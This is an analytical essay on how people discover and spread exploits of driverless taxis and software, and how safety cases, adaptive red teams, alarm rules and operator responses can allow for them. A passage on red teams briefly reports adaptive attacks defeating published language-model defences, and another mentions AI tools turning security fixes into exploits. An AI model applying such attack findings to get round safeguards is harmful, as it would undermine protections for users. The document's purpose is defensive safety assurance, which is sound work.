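| Eligible cars upgraded (Hyundai, Kia) | 30%, 28% | 41%, 40% |
| Theft claims on upgraded cars, compared with the rest | 53% lower | 46% lower |
| Thefts of the whole car | 64% lower | 52% lower |
| Vandalism claims | 61% higher | 50% higher |

Hyundai and Kia said about 60 per cent of the cars had been upgraded by July 2024. The institute's count may include scrapped cars, which would make its share too low for cars still on the road. Among Hyundais with an insurance record in December 2024, the share upgraded ranged from 42 per cent in Wyoming to 73 per cent in the places with the highest uptake, which included the District of Columbia. The District also had the highest theft rate for Hyundais in the institute's model. Owners seem to have been more willing to visit a dealer where thefts were common.

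Vandalism probably rose because thieves break in before they find out that the method no longer works. The upgraded cars carried a warning sticker on the window, but it worked only if thieves noticed and believed it. The upgrade also protected a car only if the driver locked it with the remote control, and many people habitually used the switch on the door.

By December 2024, theft claims on the eligible cars had fallen by about 70 per cent from their peak in mid-2023. The upgrade's direct effect cannot explain most of that fall. If 40 per cent of cars had the upgrade and their claims were 46 per cent lower, total claims would fall by about 18 per cent. If 60 per cent had it, as the makers say, total claims would still fall by only 28 per cent. Thefts also fell on cars without the upgrade, and the Highway Loss Data Institute suggests that news of it may have deterred thieves. The fashion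 for stealing these cars may also have passed. If the upgrade's reputation did protect other cars, comparing cars with and without it understates its effect.

The weakness remained after the fashion for stealing these cars had faded. In December 2024 the eligible cars still had 10 or 11 theft claims per 1,000 cars insured for a year, compared with fewer than three for all makes. The Hyundai Elantra and Sonata were the most stolen cars in the country in the first half of 2025, according to Auto Remarketing's *Vehicle thefts drop 23% in first half of 2025, continuing downward trend*. A group of states alleged that thieves could easily bypass the software. Three and a half years after the videos went viral, the companies agreed to offer a free metal ignition protector for every eligible car, under a settlement described in the Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Tong Leads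 Multistate Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025).

### Whether robotaxi tricks travel between cities

Protesters in San Francisco publicised the use of cones against driverless taxis in a video in 2023, and the man in Denver was using cones in 2026. He may have seen the video or thought of such a simple method himself, so the two cases do not show that one copied the other.

An operator with cars in many cities could apply Rollins's test. If people copy what they see online, incidents should rise soonest in the cities with the closest social ties to the place where a video was made. If they discover the trick themselves, incidents should depend more on how many driverless cars are on the streets and how long they have been there. The difference matters because removing a video won't stop people who discovered the trick without it.

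### From a published flaw to an attack

Computer security has far more data on how quickly people use a weakness once it becomes public. Researchers and companies publish descriptions of software flaws so that users can protect themselves, but attackers read them too. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have used in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to known use was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers had used 23 per cent of the flaws on or before the day of publication.

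*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a much more alarming figure for 2025, a mean of about minus seven days. On average, attacks began about a week before the software's maker released a fix. The mean can be negative even if many attacks begin after the fix, because some attackers use a flaw for months before anybody else finds it. This figure also counts from the fix, while Garrity's counts from publication, so the two do not contradict each other.

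*Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers exploited 91 per cent of flaws with public demonstration code within 48 hours, and one of them within 35 minutes. The percentage cannot apply to every flaw with public code, and probably covers only those that were attacked. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 21,667 flaws in the first half of 2026, of which 19 per cent, or about 4,100, had public or working exploit code. It recorded attacks on only 239 flaws in that period, which would be 6 per cent of the 4,100 even if all 239 had such code.

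AI is making the skilled part of developing an exploit easier. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) includes a programmer's account of using AI agents to find a flaw when he knew only roughly what it concerned. Google says an AI framework has turned security fixes into exploits without human involvement (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). A fix shows what was wrong, so releasing it can put everyone who has not yet installed it at greater risk. Similarly, a pedestrian who sees that a driverless taxi has started to edge round cones learns that its operator considers cones a problem.

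### Most published exploits go unused

Attackers move quickly, but they exploit only a small share of published flaws. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws they newly exploited was 1.4 per cent of the number published, according to Garrity. That share has fallen since 2023 because publication has grown much faster than exploitation. Attackers exploit about 200 flaws per half-year within a month of publication, as they did in 2024 and 2025. They are known to have exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, which is about the usual rate.

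Most flaws with a ready-made exploit have no known attacks. VulnCheck (2026), Garrity's employer, found exploits for 10,480 of the flaws published in 2025. Of the 884 flaws that attackers were first seen using that year, about 420 dated from 2025, so at most 4 per cent of the 10,480 were known to have been used. The true rate for working exploits is probably higher, because some of the exploits were AI-generated code that did not work and some attacks go unnoticed. An analysis of 138 flaws from 2023, described in Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, found no consistent link between when someone published an exploit and when attackers used it. According to CPO Magazine, attackers may delay or not bother because some exploits are hard to carry out even with instructions and some targets are not worth the trouble.

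Ease and reward also affect how exploits of driverless vehicles spread. A laser attack on lidar is difficult and offers most people nothing, so its publication is a weak reason to expect a wave of attacks. Stopping a car with a cone is easy, and the Kia method was both easy and rewarding. A maker should therefore rank exploits by how many people could and would want to carry them out.

Even when each method is unlikely to catch on, the chance that at least one does can be high, so the list as a whole still matters. Suppose a maker knows of 50 methods and each has a 4 per cent chance of catching on (the software figure, used here only as an illustration). If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one catches on is 1 − 0.96<sup>50</sup>, or about 87 per cent.

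### When every vehicle runs the same software

In a fleet with identical software, an exploit that works on one car works on all of them at once. Independent random faults rarely stop many cars on the same day. If each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking down on a given day, the operator should expect about one breakdown a day, and ten or more only about once in nine million days. Yet four people with traffic cones stopped about ten cars in San Francisco in one night. A backup computer protects well against a random fault, but it gives no protection against an exploit if it follows the same rule as the main computer.

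A fleet with ten times as many cars gives roughly ten times as many people the chance to discover an exploit, and each exploit then works on ten times as many cars. The total number of exploits, counting each one once for every car it works on, therefore grows about a hundredfold. Harm should grow more slowly, because it also depends on how many people want to use the exploits they know about.

Running different software on different cars would limit how many cars an exploit works on, but the maker would have to test and maintain every version. It would not prevent the most common exploit, blocking a car's path on foot, because any responsible maker's car stops for a person in its way.

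The same uniformity helps with repairs. Nearly two years after Hyundai and Kia released their upgrade, only about 40 per cent of eligible cars had it, because millions of owners each had to get it installed. The operator of a driverless fleet can update all its cars remotely, so a single fix could end an exploit everywhere within days. In the Bass example, a fix in week 4 would come before nine in ten of the eventual users had started. But a faulty update would reach every car just as quickly.

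## Writing a safety case that allows for people who adapt

A driverless fleet's mileage is good evidence of how often its cars break down, but weaker evidence of how often people will exploit them, because an exploit can spread after those miles were driven.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a certain kind of event, and each mile carries the same small probability *r* of that event. The chance of this record is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. At 95 per cent confidence, the rate is therefore no higher than about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

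Stumpf reports 270 million driverless miles for Waymo. If, hypothetically, nobody had trapped one of the cars and seriously injured a passenger over that distance, the upper limit on the rate of such events would be one per 90 million miles, or about one every five months for a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week.

This limit depends on stationarity, the assumption that the rate of hazardous events stays the same over time. Suppose the true rate is at the limit today and then doubles every six months as people copy one another. After two years it would be 16 times as high, at one event per 5.6 million miles, or about one every ten days. The fleet would have about 25 events on average over those two years, instead of the five or so at a constant rate. The six-month doubling time is invented, but even if the rate took a year to double, there would be an event about every six weeks by the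 end of the two years.

Adding the new miles to the old record would hide much of the change. After the two years of faster growth, the fleet would have had 25 events in 686 million miles. The average rate would be one event per 27 million miles, about a fifth of the current rate.

The limit could also be wrong today if the rate has already been rising. If the rate had doubled every six months throughout the record, while the fleet drove a steady 4 million miles a week, the early miles would be weak evidence of the current rate. The same clean record would support a limit of only one event per 42 million miles.

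### What conservative Bayesian methods can repair

A maker also has evidence from design reviews, simulation and track tests. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the road record, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that he can defend and derives the least favourable conclusion consistent with them.

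*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to the claim that a driverless car causes no more deaths per mile than American drivers, who cause about one per 92 million miles. Under the rule of three, supporting this claim takes 275 million miles without a death. With the method, an assessor who was already 90 per cent confident that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million, while one who was only 10 per cent confident would need 476 million. Good engineering evidence therefore reduces the mileage required, but an assessor cannot add unjustified optimism by choosing a convenient distribution.

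Zhao and colleagues also consider a car that moves to a new city after 69 million miles without a death. The assessor states a confidence φ that the death rate in the new city will be no higher than in the old one. If φ is 100 per cent, the car needs no further testing to support the same claim. At 99 per cent it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80 per cent about 170 million more. If φ is 10 per cent or less, no record from the old city, however long, guarantees any confidence in the claim.

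The same reasoning applies to one city in two different years. Here φ includes the maker's confidence that people will not exploit the cars more next year than they did this year. Past mileage cannot justify that confidence, because the people those cars met may not yet have learned how to exploit them. If the maker sets φ at 99 per cent without other evidence, it assumes most of what it needs to prove.

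*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an easier case, in which a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In its numerical example, difficult situations fall from 14 to 9 per cent of the total, which supports 90 per cent confidence that summer is no worse. Even so, 1,000 driving situations without a failure in winter provide only as much evidence as about 120 in summer. Weather records give the assessor a reason to expect an easier summer, but there are no similar records for predicting what pedestrians will know about the cars by then.

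The method also depends on what the fleet records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that could either intervene needlessly or fail to intervene. They found that logs that omit the type of each failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A log of emergency stops has a similar gap if it does not show whether somebody forced each stop.

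### The adversary model

To defend any value of φ, a maker has to describe who might exploit its cars and why. Security engineers already do this. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) explain in *Security-Informed Safety* that considering security doesn't change the hazards in a safety case, but may change the likelihood of an accident because the environment is no longer benign. They recommend adding an explicit description of the attackers and their resources to the case.

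For a driverless taxi, that description could start with the kinds of people who have already interfered with one.

| Who | Motive | Means | Knowledge | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in a hurry | A few seconds saved | Stepping out | Has seen the cars stop | Potentially most people walking nearby |
| Protester or prankster | Publicity or fun | Cones, or the company's own app | Videos and friends | From a few people to about 50 at once |
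| Persistent opponent | A grudge, or a quieter street | Cones, or his own car | Practice on the same streets | Perhaps one or two in a city, with many incidents each |
| Robber or attacker | Money, or harm to the passenger | Anything that holds the car, plus tools | Knows that the car will wait | Very few so far |
| Rider or owner | Freedom from monitoring | A device bought online | The seller's instructions | Unknown, though sales would give a rough idea |

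The last column counts people, not incidents. It will go out of date first, so each entry needs a date and a range.

Adversarial risk analysis tries to estimate how attackers will respond to the maker's decisions, which a list of attackers does not show. Banks and colleagues describe a version for a shipowner who faces pirates. The owner chooses his protection, the pirates decide whether to attack, and the owner responds.

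A taxi company is in a similar position. It decides how its cars behave, someone decides whether to trap one, and the support staff respond. If staff usually free a car within two minutes, a protester has less reason to trap one, but a robber may need only one minute. A faster response would therefore change who traps the cars as well as how long passengers wait.

### Consequence and frequency

A safety case should make separate claims about how often people will use an exploit and how much harm will follow. How often they use it depends on what they have learned. The harm depends more on the support staff and the car's doors, windows and software. The maker can test all of these in staged trials.

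Suppose, using invented figures, that a maker will accept one serious injury per billion miles from people trapping its cars. If its tests support the claim that at most one blockage in 200 leads to a serious injury, it can tolerate at most one blockage of an occupied car per 5 million miles. The claim about consequences, that the car keeps its occupants safe if somebody traps it, remains useful even if blockages become more common, but it cannot show on its own that the total harm is acceptable.

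The maker may also be able to reduce how often people exploit the car. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports an online experiment in which people took the right of way from a simulated self-driving car. When the car adapted its driving to discourage this, people did it again significantly less often. The scenario was simplified, and the paper leaves open how such a policy would work alongside the fixed safety features of a real car. A maker could cite the experiment as a reason to run a trial, but not as evidence of how often people would do this on real streets.

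### Claims that expire

Bloomfield and colleagues divide the main claim in their example into two claims, that the device is acceptable now and that it will be acceptable in future. The future claim has to cover malicious events and attackers becoming more capable, which may shorten how long the device can stay in use. Any claim that rests on people's behaviour could have an expiry date for the same reason.

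A maker can estimate the date from three quantities. Let *m* be the tolerable rate divided by the highest plausible current rate, *D* the shortest plausible doubling time, and *R* the time the maker needs to notice a rise and correct it. The claim should expire after

*T* = *D* log<sub>2</sub>(*m*) − *R*

Suppose the maker can tolerate one blockage per 5 million miles and the current rate is at most one per 20 million. The rate can then double twice before it reaches the limit. If it doubles every six months and the maker needs one month to react, the claim should expire after 11 months.

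Some exploits spread faster. Thefts of Kias and Hyundais at first doubled roughly every three months or less, and at that rate the claim would last between four and five months. If the maker took about four years to get regular data, as New York did with unreadable plates, *T* would be negative and the maker should not make the claim.

The closest precedent for including a reaction time concerns AI models that people might misuse to cause large-scale harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out an argument that a model with safeguards does not raise this risk above a threshold, partly because the developer can notice and reduce a growing risk before it passes the threshold. The example allows one month for this, which the paper describes as an arbitrary stand-in. A taxi company could instead use times measured in drills and past updates.

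A safety case can also expire after a set distance. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further a fleet can drive before the risk of an accident passes an accepted level. In one of their examples, 13 vehicle-months without an accident support another 39 vehicle-months of driving. Nine cars would complete those in 4.3 months, and 90 cars in 13 days. A growing fleet therefore needs a limit in miles. It also needs an expiry date, because people can learn about the cars from videos even when the cars drive very little.

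Bishop and colleagues' calculation assumes that the probability of an accident per trip stays constant. They acknowledge that the environment on public roads will change, and suggest that it may gradually become more benign as driverless cars become more common. Other driverless cars may well be easier to share a road with, but as they become more common, more people will also know how they behave.

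An expiry date is a simple form of the dynamic safety case, in which engineers keep revising the argument while the system is in use. Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the idea in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, using an example from aviation. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) connects safety indicators to particular parts of the case so that operators can notice when risk drifts from the approved level. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes using such indicators to update confidence in the argument during operation.

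*Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which examines robots that work beside people, reports that there are still few practical examples of dynamic safety cases. That is a good reason to start by giving claims review dates, so that somebody has to look at them again even if the monitoring has failed or was never set up. The review should happen sooner after some events, such as a move to a new city, a change in how the car stops, or a popular video of a new trick.

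### Defeaters that name the next move

A useful defeater names the method people may try next, so that the maker can test it. "People may find a way round this" is too vague to test and is true of almost any countermeasure. If the taxi learns to drive round a cone, the protester may put down two cones, choose a narrower street, or park a car in front of the taxi.

Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses*, distinguish between attackers who invent a new method and those who adjust one they already have. They write about attacks on machine learning systems, but the distinction also helps here. Moving to a narrower street is an adjustment, and the maker can look for adjustments systematically by varying the place, time and number of objects. Using a parked car is a new method, which somebody has to think of. For each countermeasure, the maker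 should record at least one defeater of each kind and how it would appear in the fleet's data.

### Red teams that adapt

A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. If the team tries only the methods the maker designed the countermeasure to stop, the countermeasure will probably pass.

Researchers in machine learning learned this from repeated failures. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got round thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though the people who proposed those defences had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that such attacks cannot be automated. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a similar result for twelve defences for language models. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent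 of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero.

These percentages do not apply to taxis, because an attacker on a computer can make thousands of attempts with little effort and a person in the street cannot. The testing rules still apply. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it, and within the limits of a stated threat model. If the defenders change the defence, the attackers must start again with knowledge of the new version. So if a taxi company's software update changes how its cars respond to cones, the old red-team result is out of date.

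The same paper recommends scoring each case by the attack that works best in it, instead of averaging each method separately across all cases. Suppose three ways of trapping a taxi each work on a different 30 per cent of streets. Somebody who knows all three can trap it on 90 per cent of streets. A report that gave only the success rate of each method would make the taxi look much safer than it is.

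What a test result means also depends on how much the testers know. *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (2026), a study of ways to disguise network traffic, compares attackers who have never met a defence, attackers who have trained against it, and attackers who start untrained and learn as they go. A taxi company could use similar groups. Testers who know nothing about a countermeasure show how well it will work in its first weeks, and testers who have practised against it for a month show how well it will work later. Testers who start untrained and learn during the test would also give a rough idea of how long the countermeasure will last.

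The rule of three is misleading for such tests because it applies only to independent attempts, and a team learns from each attempt. After 30 failures, the rule would put the upper limit on the team's chance of success at 10 per cent per attempt, but the team may find a method on attempt 31 and succeed every time after that. The maker should therefore report how long the team took to find its first working method and how reliably that method worked afterwards.

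Software can help the team find ideas to test. *D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) searches in simulation for manoeuvres that a malicious driver could use to make an automated vehicle break a formally defined safety condition. Human testers can then try the manoeuvres it finds.

### A worked fragment

The following part of a safety case covers someone using an object to trap a taxi with a passenger inside. All the figures are invented. The main claim is that at most one such blockage in 200 leads to serious injury before the taxi moves off or help arrives.

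The adversary model covers up to four people on foot, or one person with a car. They can use anything they can carry, and they know the taxi will not drive into anyone. The model excludes firearms, which the maker states as a limit of the claim, and attacks on the software, which a separate security argument covers. The maker estimates that one blockage in 20 involves someone who wants to rob or hurt the passenger.

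| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater | Indicator that reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taxi recognises within 20 seconds that it is trapped, and alerts support staff | 300 staged blockages with no missed alert, which limits the miss rate to about 1% for blockages of that kind | People use something that looks like ordinary traffic, such as a double-parked car | Passengers report more than 1 blockage in 20 before the taxi does |
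| If there is a clear way out, the taxi takes it within a minute without moving towards anyone | Track trials, and simulation of the streets the fleet uses | Someone puts a second object behind the taxi | The share of blockages that the taxi escapes falls by a quarter |
| In at least half of hostile attacks, the taxi keeps attackers out for ten minutes, and the passenger can still get out | Red-team trials on an empty car with tools a person could carry, and separate exit trials with volunteers | Attackers bring better tools | Anyone breaks a window or gets in while a passenger is aboard |
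| Help arrives within ten minutes in at least four cases out of five | Drills at night and at weekends | Attackers choose streets where help is slow, or trap several taxis at once | Help takes longer than ten minutes in more than one real case in five |
| The taxi does not stay where standing still is dangerous | A map of junctions, level crossings and fire station exits, with a tested way of clearing each | Protesters choose these places because a stopped car causes more disruption there | Any blockage at a mapped place lasts more than a minute |
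| People trap occupied taxis no more than once per 5 million miles | Records from the past six months, including cases without damage or a police report | A video teaches the method to many more people | Six cases in 13 weeks, or the expiry date, whichever comes first |

The first five sub-claims are about consequences, and the last is about frequency. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would have about ten cases in 13 weeks if it were at the limit, so six cases in that time is an early warning.

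The figure of one in 200 comes from multiplying three probabilities. One blockage in 20 is hostile, the attackers get in within ten minutes in half of those, and help takes longer than that in one case in five:

1/20 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/200

This calculation assumes that a break-in and a slow response are independent, which is reasonable for a random fault but not for an attacker who chooses the location. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that security threats can undermine the independence of safety barriers. If attackers learn to choose streets where help always takes more than ten minutes, the last factor becomes 1, and one blockage in 40 leads to serious injury. The rate would also rise to one in 40 if, instead, robbers copied the pranksters and the hostile share rose from one in 20 to one in four.

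With either change, the maker could tolerate only one blockage per 25 million miles. A fleet with one per 20 million would already exceed that limit, even though the number of blockages had not risen. The maker should therefore base the fourth sub-claim on the slowest streets instead of the average, and treat the hostile share as another claim that expires.

Real incidents should count against these sub-claims as soon as they happen. After the Marina District attack, for example, the maker would have to reopen the sub-claims about leaving, keeping attackers out and getting help.

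A change to one sub-claim can also affect others. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls this a ripple effect and notes that standards require revisions but give little guidance on how to carry them out. For example, if the maker lets the taxi reverse out of a blockage, it has to show that the taxi will not hit a child behind it. It also has to repeat the red-team trials, because an attacker may now put the object behind the taxi first.

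The indicators in the table come from the claims they test. Hawkins and Ryan, who work on the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York, recommend this approach because current practice often relies on whatever data are available. A fleet might already record every hard stop, for example, but not how long a frightened passenger waited for someone to answer.

### Objections

No maker can list every way of interfering with a car, and UL acknowledges that the lists in its standard are incomplete. But many methods have the same effect. A cone, a shopping trolley and a parked car all leave the taxi unable to move, so a claim about what happens to a trapped passenger covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. Bloomfield and colleagues separate the threats that a system is designed to withstand from those beyond its design, which include threats its designers chose to ignore and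 threats they do not know about. A safety case can make the same distinction and state which attackers it leaves out. Some unexpected threats will remain, so the maker also needs evidence that it can respond quickly.

A safety case is about the risk to the passenger, which is the same whoever is to blame, so it should cover deliberate interference even when that is a crime. Other critics would leave such crimes to the police. A maker should not carry all the blame for what a robber does, but it cannot count on a prosecution either, as Waymo found in Denver. The car industry already accepts responsibility for planning against one kind of crime. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) notes that the standard on vehicle cybersecurity requires manufacturers to argue that their cars are adequately protected from hackers. A maker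 that wants to count on the police to deter people on the street can include that as a claim in its safety case and support it with response times and convictions.

The worry that a written analysis would teach attackers what to do has more merit, but a developer can write an analysis without publishing it. UL 4600 does not require a developer to reveal the technical content of its safety case to the public or to other companies, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial 2021 guide by a principal contributor to the standard. The standard does require an independent assessor, who may work for the developer. Keeping the details of a laser attack confidential is sensible because few people could work them out. Keeping the traffic cone tactic secret would achieve nothing, because videos of it have been public since 2023. A countermeasure that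 works only while nobody understands it should have an early expiry date.

People exploit human drivers too. They cut in front of cautious ones, and they rob taxi drivers. A fair safety case should count this. Some passengers who were harassed in a Waymo still felt safer there than with a human driver. But people have had more than a century to learn how human drivers behave, so the rate of harm from exploiting them has probably stabilized. A comparison made in a driverless fleet's first year compares that fairly stable rate with one that may still be rising, so it should also have an expiry date.

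The most serious objection to guarding against adversaries is that it could make the car more dangerous for everyone else. The University of York's *Impact of security on safety* notes that an emergency brake can itself be a hazard, because the middle of a junction could be a dangerous place to stop. Sudden stops can also cause rear-end collisions, and if a taxi is slow and overcautious, people may drive themselves instead, which is probably more dangerous. The maker should count these injuries in the same total as those from interference. If a countermeasure prevents two injuries a year from trapped cars but causes three from hard braking, the maker should reject it.

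Allowing for adversaries does not always require more caution, though. In the worked fragment, the passenger is often safer if the taxi leaves sooner, and better glass or a faster response from support staff does not slow the taxi.

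## Detecting and countering exploits after deployment

An operator that spots an exploit early may be able to change its cars before most people learn of it. Its staff have to notice that something has changed, work out whether the change is deliberate, choose a response, deploy it, and then check whether people have found another exploit. Delay at any step gives the exploit more time to spread.

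### Signals that come before a crash

Crash counts detect exploits too late, because most interference doesn't cause a crash. In the safety case fragment above, one in 200 blockages of an occupied taxi led to serious injury. If blockages rose from two a week to six, the first serious injury would still come after about 33 weeks on average, and a single injury would not show that blockages had increased.

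Unexplained stops can be an early sign of an exploit. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which BMW applied to its Personal Pilot L3 system, gives the example of a team that works around the clock to review every minimal risk manoeuvre (a car bringing itself to a safe stop) in a fleet. A taxi company would have to review other stops too, because a car waiting behind a cone may never start such a manoeuvre.

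Calls to remote staff are probably the best single source of evidence of exploits, since each one comes with a time, a place and usually video. Riders can report what the software misses, such as a man holding the bumper. Staff should also look for places, people and vehicles that recur.

Online videos can warn an operator about a trick before anyone tries it in the cities it serves, but they may appear late. The organiser of the San Francisco prank publicised it three months afterwards, whereas Waymo's booking records would have shown about 50 simultaneous orders for one dead-end street.

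Monitoring only the car will miss much of this exploitation. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring that gives an early indication when a system responds differently from how it did when it passed its safety assessment. This is a good way to find software faults, but when people exploit a taxi, only the number of people standing in its path changes. The taxi still stops for them, as it did in the assessment.

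### An alarm for weekly counts

Weekly counts of interference vary by chance, so an operator needs a rule for deciding when a rise is real. A common choice is a cumulative sum, which adds up the evidence from successive weeks.

Suppose a city normally has two interference events a week, and the operator would be concerned if the rate rose to six. If *x* is this week's count and *S* is the running sum, the rule is

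new *S* = max(0, old *S* + *x* − 3.64)

The number 3.64 comes from (6 − 2) / ln(6/2). If events occur independently, it is the weekly count that would be equally likely at either rate. The sum rises after a week with a higher count and falls after one with a lower count. It never drops below zero, so a long quiet period does not delay detection of a later rise. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches a threshold, here 8.

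If the counts over five weeks are 2, 5, 7, 4 and 8, the sum is 0, 1.36, 4.72, 5.08 and then 9.44, and the alarm sounds in the fifth week. When the true rate is six a week, the sum grows by an average of 2.36 a week. Dividing the threshold of 8 by 2.36 suggests a delay of about 3.4 weeks, but the average delay is closer to four weeks because the operator checks only once a week and the sum usually overshoots the threshold.

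A lower threshold catches the rise sooner but gives more false alarms.

| Rule | Average time to catch a rise to six a week | False alarms while the rate stays at two |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more events in any one week | About 2 weeks | One every 14 months |
| Sum reaches 4 | About 2.5 weeks | One every 9 years |
| Sum reaches 8 | About 4 weeks | One every 650 years |

A company that watches ten kinds of event in each of 50 cities has 500 sums to check, so it may need a threshold that would seem far too cautious for a single count. With a threshold of 4, it would get about one false alarm a week, and staff might soon start ignoring the alarms. Raising the threshold to 8 would reduce that to about one every 15 months.

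In practice, false alarms will be more frequent than this, because one person can cause several events in a week. The rule is also slow to catch gradual growth. If the rate starts at two a week and doubles every six months, the sum does not tend to rise until the rate passes 3.64 a week, which takes about five months.

The operator also has to account for how much its cars drive. If a fleet doubles its mileage, two events a week become four, and the alarm will eventually sound even though the rate per mile hasn't changed. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about official crash reports, whose counts depend on how much a system drives and where, as well as how it behaves.

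### Recognising deliberate interference

An alarm shows that events have become more common, but not why. People exploiting the system can cause a run of stops, but so can roadworks, a confusing junction or a software update.

The location of unexplained stops can help staff detect exploits. Suppose they log 20 such stops in a district of 400 blocks. If the stops fell at random, the chance that some block had at least three would be less than 1 per cent. Three on one block therefore suggest a local cause, although busy blocks get more stops anyway. Someone then has to watch the video or visit the street to find out whether the cause is a person or a badly placed barrier.

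Staff also need to be able to record that they cannot tell whether an act was deliberate or accidental. If a form offers only those two options, staff will record guesses as data. New York's experience with its camera contractor shows how hard it is to correct wrong labels once the images have been deleted.

Support staff should respond quickly to a trapped passenger without waiting for this analysis, whether a double-parked van or a robber is blocking the vehicle. Motive matters more when designing a lasting fix.

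### The race between spread and repair

If an exploit spreads along the adoption curve used earlier (*p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.4 a week), about 9 per cent of its eventual users have started using it when a fix arrives after four weeks, compared with about 77 per cent when the fix takes 12 weeks.

An operator that waits for the alarm cannot meet the four-week deadline if the exploit is fairly small. Suppose a city normally has two events a week, and 100 people will eventually use a trick, each causing one extra event in the week he starts. The average weekly counts over the first six weeks are then about 3.2, 3.8, 4.6, 5.6, 7.0 and 8.5. The alarm's sum passes 8 in week 6, when 21 per cent of the users have started. If the operator then takes two weeks to test and release a fix, 38 per cent will have started by the time it is released. If it takes six weeks, 77 per cent will have started.

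Lowering the threshold to 4 would trigger the alarm only about a week earlier. The operator could save more time by acting on a video or a remote worker's report before the count rises, or by preparing responses in advance. A temporary measure can also limit the exploit while engineers work on a permanent fix.

A late fix still has some value if people use an exploit repeatedly, because it stops existing users as well as people who would have started later. For example, Hyundai and Kia's upgrade came late but still protected many of the cars that received it.

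### Choosing a response

| Response | Speed | Main cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software change | Days to months | Engineering and testing | May create a new hazard across the whole fleet |
| Withdrawal from a place or hour | Minutes to days | Lost rides | Rewards anyone who wanted the cars gone |
| Remote assistance | Minutes | Staff | Queues when many cars stop at once |
| Help for trapped riders | Minutes, once in place | Staff, training and some equipment | May do little to reduce the number of blockages |
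| Prosecution or civil suit | Months | Legal work, and finding the person | More filming, and possibly punishment of harmless protest |
| New law | Years | Political effort and enforcement | Restricts people who were exploiting nothing |

Withdrawing from an area is the quickest way to stop a local exploit, but its value depends on what the people behind the exploit want. If the San Francisco resident who put out cones wants Waymos to stay out of a dead-end street, routing the cars elsewhere solves the problem for both sides with little loss of service. If Waymo left downtown Denver because of one man throwing eggs, the withdrawal would show everyone else that the method works.

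Remote staff can do more for a car stuck behind an object than for one under attack. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), they may not drive the car, but after it has made a safe stop they may ask it to move to a better location at up to 6 km/h. That would get a taxi clear of a cone, but an attacker on foot could keep up with it.

Many blockages at once can overwhelm the staff. If 50 cars stopped together and five people each needed four minutes to free a car, the last five cars would wait 40 minutes to be freed. A company should therefore decide in advance which cars staff will free first, starting with those that have frightened passengers or block an ambulance.

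Help for trapped riders is worth providing even if it deters nobody. A rider who could sound the horn, speak to a person within seconds and have that person call the police would be better off during any kind of attack. Some riders would sound the horn as a prank, but the benefit to riders under attack outweighs the noise.

Prosecution works best against a few persistent people, because stopping one of them can prevent most of the incidents. It works poorly against a crowd of hurried pedestrians. A company can sue without a prosecutor's agreement, so it could ask a court to order a man like the one in Denver to stay away from its cars, though it would still have to identify him and show a legal wrong.

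New laws take far too long to pass to be a useful response to a particular exploit. UN experts had spent five years on the draft rules for automated driving when NHTSA asked for comments on them in January 2026. New laws are more useful for settling lasting questions, such as who may obtain a car's video and whether trapping an occupied vehicle is an offence.

### What operators did in 2025 and 2026

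Barmann mentions several of Waymo's recent problems and responses, and other incidents described earlier complete the picture.

| When | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 50 people ordered cars to one street | Waymo stopped rides in the immediate area until the next morning |
| Summer 2025 | Four incidents of vandalism in San Francisco | Authorities charged a man with felony vandalism by mid-August |
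| December 2025 | Cars froze at junctions during a power cut in San Francisco | Seven months later, the mayor was still asking the state for rules on emergencies |
| May 2026 | Cars drove into flooded streets in San Antonio | Voluntary recall the same month |
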